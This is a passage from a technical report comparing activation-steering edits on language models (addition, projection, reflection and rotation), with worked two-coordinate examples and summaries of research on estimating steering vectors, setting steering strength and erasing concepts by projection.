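# Adding to, projecting, reflecting and rotating model activations: a comparison

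## What addition, projection, reflection and rotation do to an activation

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them, and steering edits those numbers partway through. Researchers have used it to make answers more truthful, less toxic or more positive in tone. Most methods assume that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. An edit can push the model's internal state along that direction (addition), remove the state's component along it (projection), reverse that component (reflection) or turn the state (rotation). These edits have different effects when applied to more than one input, although their formulas look similar and those for projection and reflection differ only by a factor of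 2.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

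Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers communicate. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule, leaving out some rescaling, as

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

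An activation, h, is the vector for one token at one layer. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added up to that point. An activation has a few hundred coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Because the stream is a running sum, an edit at one layer stays in it for all later layers unless one of them takes it out again. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that, reading information from the stream and adding its negative. They also pointed out that nothing in the arithmetic singles out the stream's coordinate axes. One could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave as before. A concept therefore has no reason to line up with coordinate 1,207 or any other, and people look for it along arbitrary directions. (Individual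 neurons inside the MLPs are a different matter, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, have reopened the case for studying those. Steering vectors remain residual-stream directions for the most part.)

The edits need only two pieces of vector arithmetic. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so (4,3)·(1,0) = 4 + 0 = 4. The length of a vector, ‖h‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself, which gives (4,3) a length of 5. Now take a concept direction v of length 1. The dot product ρ = h·v is how far the activation reaches along v, and this is its score. Subtract ρv from h and the remainder, r, lies at right angles to v:

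h = ρv + r

Determining which side an activation is on also requires a boundary, m. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a direction and a boundary for honesty. They built 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One version of the instructions tells the model to report truthfully, and the other tells it to deflect. They trained a classifier on the resulting activations, then used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the direction and its threshold as the boundary. Scores above m corresponded to honest answers. For toxicity, the good side is below m, and the worked example later in this report uses that convention.

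### Are concepts really directions?

These operations rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, adding or subtracting a multiple of a concept's direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and the dot product of an activation with that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts a model uses, and the weak version covers some.

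The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral. These shapes complicate every edit in this comparison. A weekday has no opposite, so it is unclear what reflecting one should produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of moving between weekdays inside a model, for example from Tuesday to Friday. Steps along the fitted curve changed the output smoothly and in order, while steps along the straight line produced outputs far from the model's normal range.

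The weak version, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues complain that anyone faced with a counterexample can reply that it wasn't one of the "some". They want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and their best illustration comes from a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to read black versus white stones from its activations reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers kept the same model but redefined the feature as "mine" versus "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

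Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a linear rule can read a concept off an activation and whether the model uses that reading to produce its output. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters a great deal for steering, because an edit along a direction the model never uses would change the rule's score but not the text.

Still, recent evidence tends to support the weak version. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, split activations into approximately straight and curved parts and found most of the interpretable content in the straight part, except on tasks with a known curved geometry. Models can also use a curved concept linearly. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model stores numbers on a curve but compares them along a single direction.

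In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear classifiers on the full activations of seven models, on the same activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. They used four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the concepts people most often steer. Classifiers trained on the rescaled activations did about as well as those trained on the full ones, while those trained on lengths alone did little better than guessing. So an activation's direction seems to encode these concepts. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

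### Three edits that change only the score

Addition, projection and reflection all leave r alone and replace ρ with something else.

Addition puts the same multiple of v onto every activation: h + αv. The new score is ρ + α.

Projection sets every activation's score to the same constant, whatever the score was before. If that constant is the boundary, the new score is m.

Reflection moves the score to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. The new score is 2m − ρ.

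Addition, projection and reflection each give a straight line when the new score is plotted against the old one, with slopes of 1, 0 and −1 respectively. The slope is the factor by which the edit multiplies the difference between two activations' scores. If a toxic activation scores 5 more than a civil one, addition keeps the gap at 5 because it shifts both scores equally. Projection reduces the gap to 0, and reflection reverses it, so the civil activation now has a toxicity score 5 higher than the toxic one.

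One formula covers projection, reflection and everything between them:

h′ = h − β(ρ − m)v

The new score is (1 − β)ρ + βm. An edit strength β of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, ½ moves it halfway to the boundary, 1 projects it onto the boundary and 2 reflects it across the boundary. A strength of 1.5 moves it to the other side, half as far from the boundary as it started, and a strength above 2 moves it past its mirror image. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the two main cases, projection and reflection, with the boundary at zero. The method subtracts the component along the direction once to erase a concept and twice to switch it. Herbster and colleagues use the version with a boundary and an adjustable strength. Their coefficient is half of β, so a coefficient of 1 gives a full reflection, and they edit only activations on the wrong side of the boundary.

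Addition is a limiting case of this family. No fixed β and m produce it exactly, because addition moves every activation by the same amount, while the formula's step grows with the distance from the boundary. But with the boundary very far away, at −600, and β set to 0.01, an activation with score 4 moves by −6.04 and one with score −1 moves by −5.99, which is close to adding −6 to both scores.

The formula needs a v of length 1, but using another length produces no error message. Gaintseva and colleagues define the steering vector as the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it, and describe rescaling it to length 1 as optional. Rescaling is optional for addition, where α can be adjusted instead, but projection and reflection require it. The vector appears twice in the formula, in the dot product and in the subtraction, so with m = 0 a vector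 of length L turns β into βL². With L = 2, projection changes a score of 4 to −12 instead of 0. A vector of length about 1.41 turns every projection into a reflection, and with one of length 0.1, projection removes only 1% of the score. Herbster and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a unit vector for measuring scores and, for addition, a copy rescaled to the length of the average gap between the honest and dishonest groups.

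### Two activations, four edits

In this example, invented for this report, activations have only two coordinates. The toxicity direction is v = (1,0), so the first coordinate is the toxicity score, and the boundary is at m = 0. The second coordinate stands for everything else the activation encodes. One activation, (4,3), is toxic, and another, (−1,3), is civil. Rotation here means a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x,y) to (−y,x).

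| Edit | (4,3) becomes | Length (was 5) | (−1,3) becomes | Length (was 3.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of −6 | (−2,3) | 3.61 | (−7,3) | 7.62 |
| Projection | (0,3) | 3 | (0,3) | 3 |
| Reflection | (−4,3) | 5 | (1,3) | 3.16 |
| Quarter turn | (−3,4) | 5 | (−3,−1) | 3.16 |

Addition, reflection and the quarter turn all move the toxic activation to the civil side, and projection leaves it neutral. Someone looking only at this activation could argue for any of the four.

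The problem is clearest with the civil activation, which needed no edit. Addition pushes it much further out than either activation started and more than doubles its length. Projection moves it slightly, onto the boundary. Reflection does the most harm, moving it to (1,3) and making it toxic. Reflecting every activation swaps the two sides, which is a sensible way to exchange two concepts but a poor way to suppress one. The usual remedy is a gate, a rule that edits an activation only when it lies on the wrong side.

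Rotation is the only one of the four operations that also changes the second coordinate. In a real model, with thousands of coordinates, one picks a plane that contains v and a second direction perpendicular to v, and rotates activations within that plane. *Selective Steering* (2026) writes the operation as a sum of two parts, one that leaves everything outside the plane unchanged and one that rotates the part inside it, and proves that the activation's length stays the same. If η is the coordinate along the second direction, rotating by θ changes the score from ρ to ρ cos θ − η sin θ.

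For a quarter turn, the new toxicity score is −η, the negative of the old second coordinate. Both activations end up with a score of −3 because both started with a second coordinate of 3. Their old toxicity scores become their new second coordinates, 4 and −1, so a classifier could still read them along the second direction. If the toxic activation had been (4,−3), the same turn would have sent it to (3,4), still on the toxic side. Whether a fixed turn works depends on the second coordinate, so the choice of plane and angle matters much more than the toy example suggests.

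### How far each edit moves an activation

Since r is perpendicular to v, ‖h‖² = ρ² + ‖r‖² by the Pythagorean theorem. An edit that changes only the score therefore changes the squared length by the new score squared minus the old score squared. The formulas below follow from this, and those for rotation also use the geometry of a circle.

| Edit | New score | Distance moved | Change in squared length |
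|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | ρ + α | ∣α∣ | α(α + 2ρ) |
| Projection | m | ∣ρ − m∣ | m² − ρ² |
| Reflection | 2m − ρ | 2∣ρ − m∣ | 4m(m − ρ) |
| Rotation by θ | ρ cos θ − η sin θ | 2√(ρ² + η²) sin(∣θ∣/2) | 0 |

Addition shortens an activation only if the amount added to the score has the opposite sign to the score and is less than twice its size, which is why adding −6 shortened (4,3) but lengthened (−1,3). Projection to zero never lengthens an activation. Reflection always moves an activation twice as far as projection onto the same boundary. It moves (4,3) by 8 and (−1,3) by 2, while projection moves them by 4 and 1. The quarter turn keeps their lengths the same but still moves them by 7.07 and 4.47.

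Reflection keeps length too, but only when the boundary is at zero. With the boundary at m = 1, reflection takes (4,3) to (−2,3), which lowers the squared length from 25 to 13. It takes (−1,3) to (3,3), which raises the squared length from 10 to 18. In general, an activation gets longer if it starts on the same side of the boundary as zero and shorter if it starts on the other side. Reflecting about zero always keeps the length, but it may not move the activation across the real boundary. If the boundary is at −2, for example, reflecting about zero takes a toxic score of 1 to −1, which is still toxic.

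Reflecting (4,3) about m = 1 gives (−2,3), the same result as adding −6 to the first coordinate. For any single activation, adding the right vector gives the same result as any projection or reflection. The edits differ in how they change a whole population of activations, and a demonstration on one prompt cannot show that difference.

Length matters because the model rescales the activation before each layer reads the residual stream, a step that the two-coordinate picture leaves out. To a first approximation, the layer receives the activation's proportions without its overall size. After the addition, the civil activation (−7,3) still has a second coordinate of 3, but that coordinate's share of the total length has dropped from 0.95 to 0.39. Addition therefore changes only the score in the vector itself, but it changes both coordinates in the next layer's input. Projection has the reverse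 effect on the toxic activation, raising the second coordinate from 0.6 of the length to all of it.

In practice, additions are often large enough to change an activation's length substantially. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation, and strong additions risk pushing activations to places where the model's output degrades. If the activation's score is near zero, adding a vector of equal length makes the activation 1.41 times as long and cuts every other component to 71% of its former share of the length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that length affects fluency even though it carries almost no information about the concept, so it isn't clear that keeping the length fixed is safer.

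### What decides between them

Addition shifts an activation's score by a known amount but doesn't guarantee that the score changes sides. Adding −6 to a toxicity score of 10, for example, leaves it at 4, still on the toxic side. Projection makes all scores along v equal. Reflection moves every activation to the other side, including those that should have stayed. Rotation by a fixed angle guarantees only that the activation keeps its length. Guarantees about an activation's score don't guarantee what the model writes.

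Changing an activation along one concept's direction can also change its scores for other concepts. Models probably encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so, as Mackey and colleagues explain, concept directions can be only approximately at right angles to one another. If the directions for toxicity and bluntness had a dot product of 0.1, the reflection that changed the toxicity score of (4,3) by −8 would change its bluntness score by −0.8. Some versions of projection account for such correlations in the data, but they also move activations along directions other than v.

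The effect of an edit may not last, because later layers keep adding to the residual stream and may restore the concept from parts of the activation, or from other tokens, that the edit did not change.

Projection is the only one of the four operations that can't be undone. It sends both (4,3) and (−1,3) to (0,3), so the original activation can't be recovered from (0,3) alone. An addition can be reversed by subtracting the same vector, a reflection by reflecting again, and a rotation by rotating back.

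## Estimating a concept direction and adding it

Addition is the simplest of the four edits, and most of the work goes into finding the vector to add. People who use it mostly follow the same recipe:

1. Collect two sets of text, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at each layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of one set from the average of the other. Alternatively, train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart and use its weights.
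4. Add the vector while the model runs, trying different layers, token positions and strengths on examples that played no part in steps 1 to 3.
5. Do the same with a random vector of equal length.

Step 5 is a control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction changes what a model writes. Projection, reflection and rotation also need a direction, so a fault in the first three steps affects them too.

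### Three methods from 2023

Three papers established the method within about six months. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They took 5,918 true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones, and the best classifier was right 83.3% of the time on held-out answers. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers toward the true side at every token the model generated. A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so a constant shift in a head's output is also a constant shift in the stream. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, truthfulness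 rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A single pair of prompts can be enough to estimate a concept direction, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations on a blank prompt from its activations on "weddings" and added the difference while the model continued other text. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the edit. They also reported that a vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt left a hateful sentence hateful, although "Love" minus "Hate" had worked on the same sentence. A wedding vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences about weddings.

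*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, A or B, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for hallucination raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, worked poorly. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

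### Choosing the examples

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separated by answer letter as well as by behavior. If the answer showing the behavior were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such an accident can harm steering. They sorted the training examples for ten concepts into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's mean. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction,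 where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. Its score on AxBench, a steering benchmark that runs from 0 to 2, fell by 46%, from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data.

Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, but that requires knowing what the unwanted topic is. Xenos and colleagues' own method doesn't need topic labels. It finds directions along which the target concept's activations vary a lot and those of the other concepts vary little, and keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along them. The resulting vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data and had a similarity of only 0.071 to the topic direction.

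For many concepts it isn't obvious what the contrast set should contain. Weddings, for example, have no opposite. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation on a sample of general training text. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau collected 500 passages that express a concept and contrasted them with either 500 that express its opposite or 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

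Their paper also suggests a quick way to inspect a finished vector, which is to add it at a very high strength and look at the most likely next tokens. The vector then outweighs everything else in the activation, so those tokens depend on it alone. At strength 200, the vector for joy gave "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and the one for math gave "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The vector for lying gave "absurd", "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual", which suggests that it contains much besides lying.

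### Difference of means or classifier weights

The difference of means and the classifier's weights usually point in different directions. A classifier gives less weight to coordinates in which activations vary widely within each set, because those are unreliable for telling the sets apart. The difference of means ignores this variation. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) state that the best direction under Fisher's discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the within-group scatter, and that it matches the plain difference of means when the scatter is the same in all directions.

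Suppose the means of two groups differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, and the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. The difference of means points along (1,1), while the discriminant points along (9,1), about 39 degrees away. The discriminant is better for deciding which group an activation belongs to, but it is the wrong direction for moving one group onto the other, because a shift along (9,1) that closes the gap of 2 in the first coordinate moves the second by only 0.22.

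The difference of means is the natural vector to add, and the classifier is the natural way to measure the score and decide which side an activation is on. But a direction that separates two sets well may still fail to control the output, so step 4 of the recipe is necessary for both. Both vectors can also miss a concept entirely. Pham and colleagues point out that if two sets have the same average and differ only in spread, the difference of means is zero.

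### Choosing the layer and the tokens

There is no known formula for the best layer, so researchers try them all. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective after that. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that for broad traits such as joy or optimism, steering at middle to late layers produced top-ranked tokens more closely related to the concept.

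Papers differ more on which tokens to edit. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position in the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) adds it only at the last prompt token and the first few generated tokens. It also describes schedules in which the strength decreases over the course of the answer. An early edit can affect later tokens without being repeated, because attention carries information forward from the edited tokens.

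The more settings someone tries, the more likely one of them is to score well by chance. Xenos and colleagues therefore chose settings by three-fold cross-validation, tuning on two thirds of the prompts, testing on the remaining third, and rotating the thirds. They also compared steering with a one-line instruction in the prompt. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, the unedited model scored 0.17, the ordinary difference of means 0.48, their own method 0.84 and the instruction 1.03. Their method did beat the instruction on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

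### What a constant shift guarantees

Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't hide the concept. Suppose half the activations are toxic, with an average toxicity score of 4, and the other half are civil, with an average of −1. The covariance between the score and a label that is 1 for toxic and 0 for civil is ¼ × 5 = 1.25. Adding −6 to every score leaves the gap between the averages at 5, so the covariance is still 1.25. The same holds for every coordinate, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. A linear classifier with a threshold of 1.5 before the edit works exactly as well afterward with a threshold of −4.5.

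Adding the same vector to every activation can't produce linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at the concept. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) restates a 2023 theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that guardedness holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean. A uniform shift can't make different means equal. It can still change the model's output, because the later layers don't adjust their thresholds to the shift.

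Adding the vector to only one class is a different operation with a much stronger guarantee. Adding the civil mean minus the toxic mean to every toxic activation makes the two means equal, so no linear classifier can tell the classes apart. Singh and colleagues proved that, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift) of the toxic class that make the means equal, this one moves the activations by the smallest average squared distance.

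The average squared distance that activations move is never less than the squared length of their average displacement, and the two are equal only if every activation moves by the same amount. For example, suppose two toxic activations, (4,3) and (6,1), have a mean of (5,2), and the civil mean is (−1,2). Shifting both by (−6,0) moves each a squared distance of 36. Moving both directly onto the civil mean gives squared distances of 26 and 50, which average 38, and also erases the difference between the two activations.

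However, this method requires knowing which activations are toxic. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that separated biographies of men from those of women with 96.8% accuracy. To reduce toxic text, they edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the civil mean.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Two classes with the same mean can still be told apart. Suppose toxic scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, while civil scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Shifting the toxic scores by −5 matches the means, but a toxic score of 8 becomes 3, which is four standard deviations above the civil mean. A classifier that uses distance from the mean would easily detect it.

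Singh and colleagues' second edit also matches the covariances. For a single score, it moves the activation so that it lies as many standard deviations above or below the civil mean as it did the toxic mean. The score of 8 is two standard deviations above the toxic mean, so it moves to 1. The new score is half the old one minus 3, which is the previous section's formula with an edit strength β of ½ and a boundary at −6. In this example, matching the covariance therefore falls between addition and projection.

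With many coordinates, the edit becomes

h′ = μ_civil + W(h − μ_toxic)

W = Σ_toxic^(−½) (Σ_toxic^(½) Σ_civil Σ_toxic^(½))^(½) Σ_toxic^(−½)

where μ is a class's mean, Σ is its covariance matrix, and the exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root, which plays the part of a standard deviation. Multiplying by W stretches the toxic cloud in some directions and squeezes it in others until its covariance equals that of the civil cloud. Of all affine maps of the toxic class that match both means and covariances, this one moves activations the least.

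Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, leads to the same formula. When the two classes follow Gaussian distributions, the map above moves one onto the other with the smallest average squared distance, as Singh and colleagues note. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe the special case that justifies plain addition. If the two covariance matrices are equal, W becomes the identity matrix and only the shift by the difference of means remains. The shifted toxic distribution is then identical to the civil one, so no classifier could separate them.

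That is the best theoretical case for addition, but it assumes that each class is Gaussian and that both classes have the same covariance. Abdullaev and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They found that activations for a single concept often form several clusters, so one shift can't suit them all. Their method gives each cluster its own shift and blends the shifts according to which clusters an activation lies near.

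Singh and colleagues tested what matching the covariance adds in practice, on models that are now old. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from activations on their biographies, and measured the difference in how often it recognized men's and women's professions. They also edited GPT-2 large while it continued 10,000 prompts.

| Measure | No edit | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
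|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Accuracy on professions, Llama 2 7B | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.783 |
| Share of toxic continuations, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity of continuations (lower is better) | 24.7 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Matching the covariance did better in every row that measures bias or toxicity, and slightly worse on accuracy and perplexity. In another test, on tweets in two American dialects, the two edits did about equally well. The covariance is also harder to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, a mean has 4,096 numbers and a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million, too many to determine from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues first compressed Llama 2's activations to 768 coordinates.

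### Why the strength is hard to set

Adding the same vector affects activations differently, partly because their lengths differ. A vector of length 10, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 20 by 27 degrees but one of length 200 by only 3. Activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. Because the shift then varies between activations, it can change their covariance with the concept label. This change should be small, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths carry almost no information about such concepts.

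Li and colleagues instead measure the strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, so a strength of 5 means roughly the same thing in a head with large outputs as in one with small outputs.

Neither rule accounts for the activation's current score. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes addition because the result depends on how much of the behavior was already present, so a given strength doesn't produce a standard amount of it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the push when the activation already points in the desired direction. In the honesty experiment from the previous section, Herbster and colleagues found that uniform addition left activations further from their target as the strength rose.

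Even for one prompt, adding the vector more strongly doesn't always make a desired word more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which the vector acts directly on the probabilities of the next token. Each token z has a number M(z), which measures how much more likely it is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. Adding the vector at strength α multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)), after which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. As α increases, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. That average also rises with α, so almost every token eventually becomes less likely.

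For example, take three tokens with M equal to 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle token rises from 9% to a peak of 32% at a strength of 2.25, then falls to 6% at a strength of 5, where the third token has nearly all the probability. With a different prompt that gives starting probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the middle token peaks at a strength of 0.8, so no single strength is best for both prompts.

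In the same simplified model, the damage to ordinary prediction grows with the square of the strength near zero. The model starts at the best predictions it can make, so a small step in any direction does almost no damage. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter but the effect only to about half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven real models and twelve concepts. The probabilities of most concept tokens rose and then fell as predicted, and the damage curve was U-shaped around zero. At very large strengths the damage leveled off, because the output no longer depended on the prompt and couldn't get much worse.

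They recommend first finding the strength at which the model visibly breaks down, for instance by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens. They then pick the strength below that point that gives the most of the concept within a fixed limit on lost quality. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses a simpler rule, trying strengths at regular intervals from −2 to 2 and keeping the largest one at which the effect is still rising. Both rules give one strength for all prompts, so they can't solve the problem of the three tokens.

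### Sharp directions

Earlier work found that difference-of-means vectors push behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace this to a small part of the vector. They score a steering vector by the probability that the model's first token is one that signals the desired behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then measure the curvature of this score as the vector changes slightly in each direction, and call the 15 directions with the most curvature "sharp". A small change to the vector along these directions can have large effects that vary between inputs.

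The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three layers per model and four tasks (positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusing harmful requests), for a total of 36 conditions. Each task had 20 contrasting pairs for estimating the vector, 12 prompts for estimating the curvature and 100 for testing, with no overlap.

The sharp directions typically contained 1–5% of the vector's squared length. A random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in these directions, so the difference of means overlaps with them more than expected by chance. Removing that part hardly changes the vector, since its cosine similarity with the original stays above 0.974 and its length falls by less than 3%.

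Azizi and colleagues report that the removal reduces the vector's curvature by a median factor of 4. This factor is the ratio of the largest curvature in any direction to the 16th largest, so it compares the upper limit on any vector's curvature before the removal with the upper limit afterwards. The original vector's curvature was far below the first limit, because at most about 5% of its squared length lay in sharp directions. With a ratio of 4, a rough calculation puts its curvature at no more than 1.15 times the second limit. The factor of 4 therefore doesn't show whether the actual reduction was large or negligible.

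They also steered with the sharp part alone, scaled up to full length. This reversed the intended behavior on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Random directions gave reversal rates of 60–86% in most conditions. The paper's measure may partly explain these high rates, because it counts an input as reversed if the wrong token is more likely than the right one after steering, even if it was already more likely before. Rates near 100%, as for correcting misconceptions on Llama, do stand out from the random ones, but rates of 53% or 60% don't.

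The results on longer text are more convincing. The vector without its sharp part did better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. For positive sentiment at one layer of Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a larger test on correcting misconceptions, with 200 prompts per condition, it did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.011 to 0.089. The small reduction in the vector's length can't easily explain these gains. On misconceptions, flipping the sign of vectors that pointed the wrong way did worse than removing the sharp part in eight of ten conditions.

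## Erasing a concept by projection

Unlike a uniform shift, projection can hide a concept from every linear predictor, and it doesn't require labels for the activations it edits. How much else it destroys depends on which direction it removes and where the activations end up. Much of the theory dates from 2020 to 2023, when researchers were trying to remove gender from word vectors and biographies.

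### From one projection to thirty-five

Early attempts removed hand-picked directions. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences such as "he" minus "she" as directions and set neutral words' components along them to zero. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this only covered up the bias.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learns from data which directions to remove. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then projects out the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier gives the same output for every activation. It repeats this with a new classifier trained on the projected activations until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. For a concept with two classes, each round removes one dimension.

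The experiment used 7,500 strongly male-biased words, 7,500 strongly female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the two genders with 100% accuracy before projection and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds of projection.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows why one round isn't enough. Half of the activations are toxic, with mean (1,0), and half are civil, with mean (−1,0). Across all of them, each coordinate has a variance of 2, and the covariance between the two coordinates is 1:

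Σ = [[2,1],[1,2]]

The class means differ only in x₁, but the best linear classifier has weights along (2,−1). Part of x₁ varies with x₂ for reasons unrelated to toxicity, and subtracting half of x₂ cancels that part. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, this classifier is right 92% of the time. Projecting out (2,−1) moves the class means to (0.2,0.4) and (−0.2,−0.4), so they still differ, and a new classifier is right 61% of the time. Projecting out the new classifier's direction lowers accuracy to 50%, but only by removing the last dimension and sending every activation to (0,0).

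Projecting out the difference of means, (1,0), erases the concept in one round. Every activation becomes (0,x₂), and both class means become (0,0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed fewer of the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of biased associations between words.

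### Linear guardedness and zero covariance

A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one direction suffices. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined a concept as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts it more accurately than guessing the majority class. *LEACE* uses a definition based on loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor, b + w·h, has a lower average loss than the best constant, whichever nonnegative convex loss is used. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimizes.

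They proved the theorem from the previous section, that guardedness holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean. They also proved that, for a label z that is 1 for toxic and 0 for civil, both conditions hold exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with z.

If the class means are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for both classes, because it depends only on the class mean. With a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that average prediction, so predicting the same number for every activation does at least as well. If the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference can lower a constant predictor's cross-entropy.

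The statement about covariance follows from a short formula. If a fraction p of the activations is toxic,

c = Cov(h,z) = p(1 − p)(μ_toxic − μ_civil)

and c is zero exactly when the means are equal. In the example, c = ¼ × (2,0) = (0.5,0).

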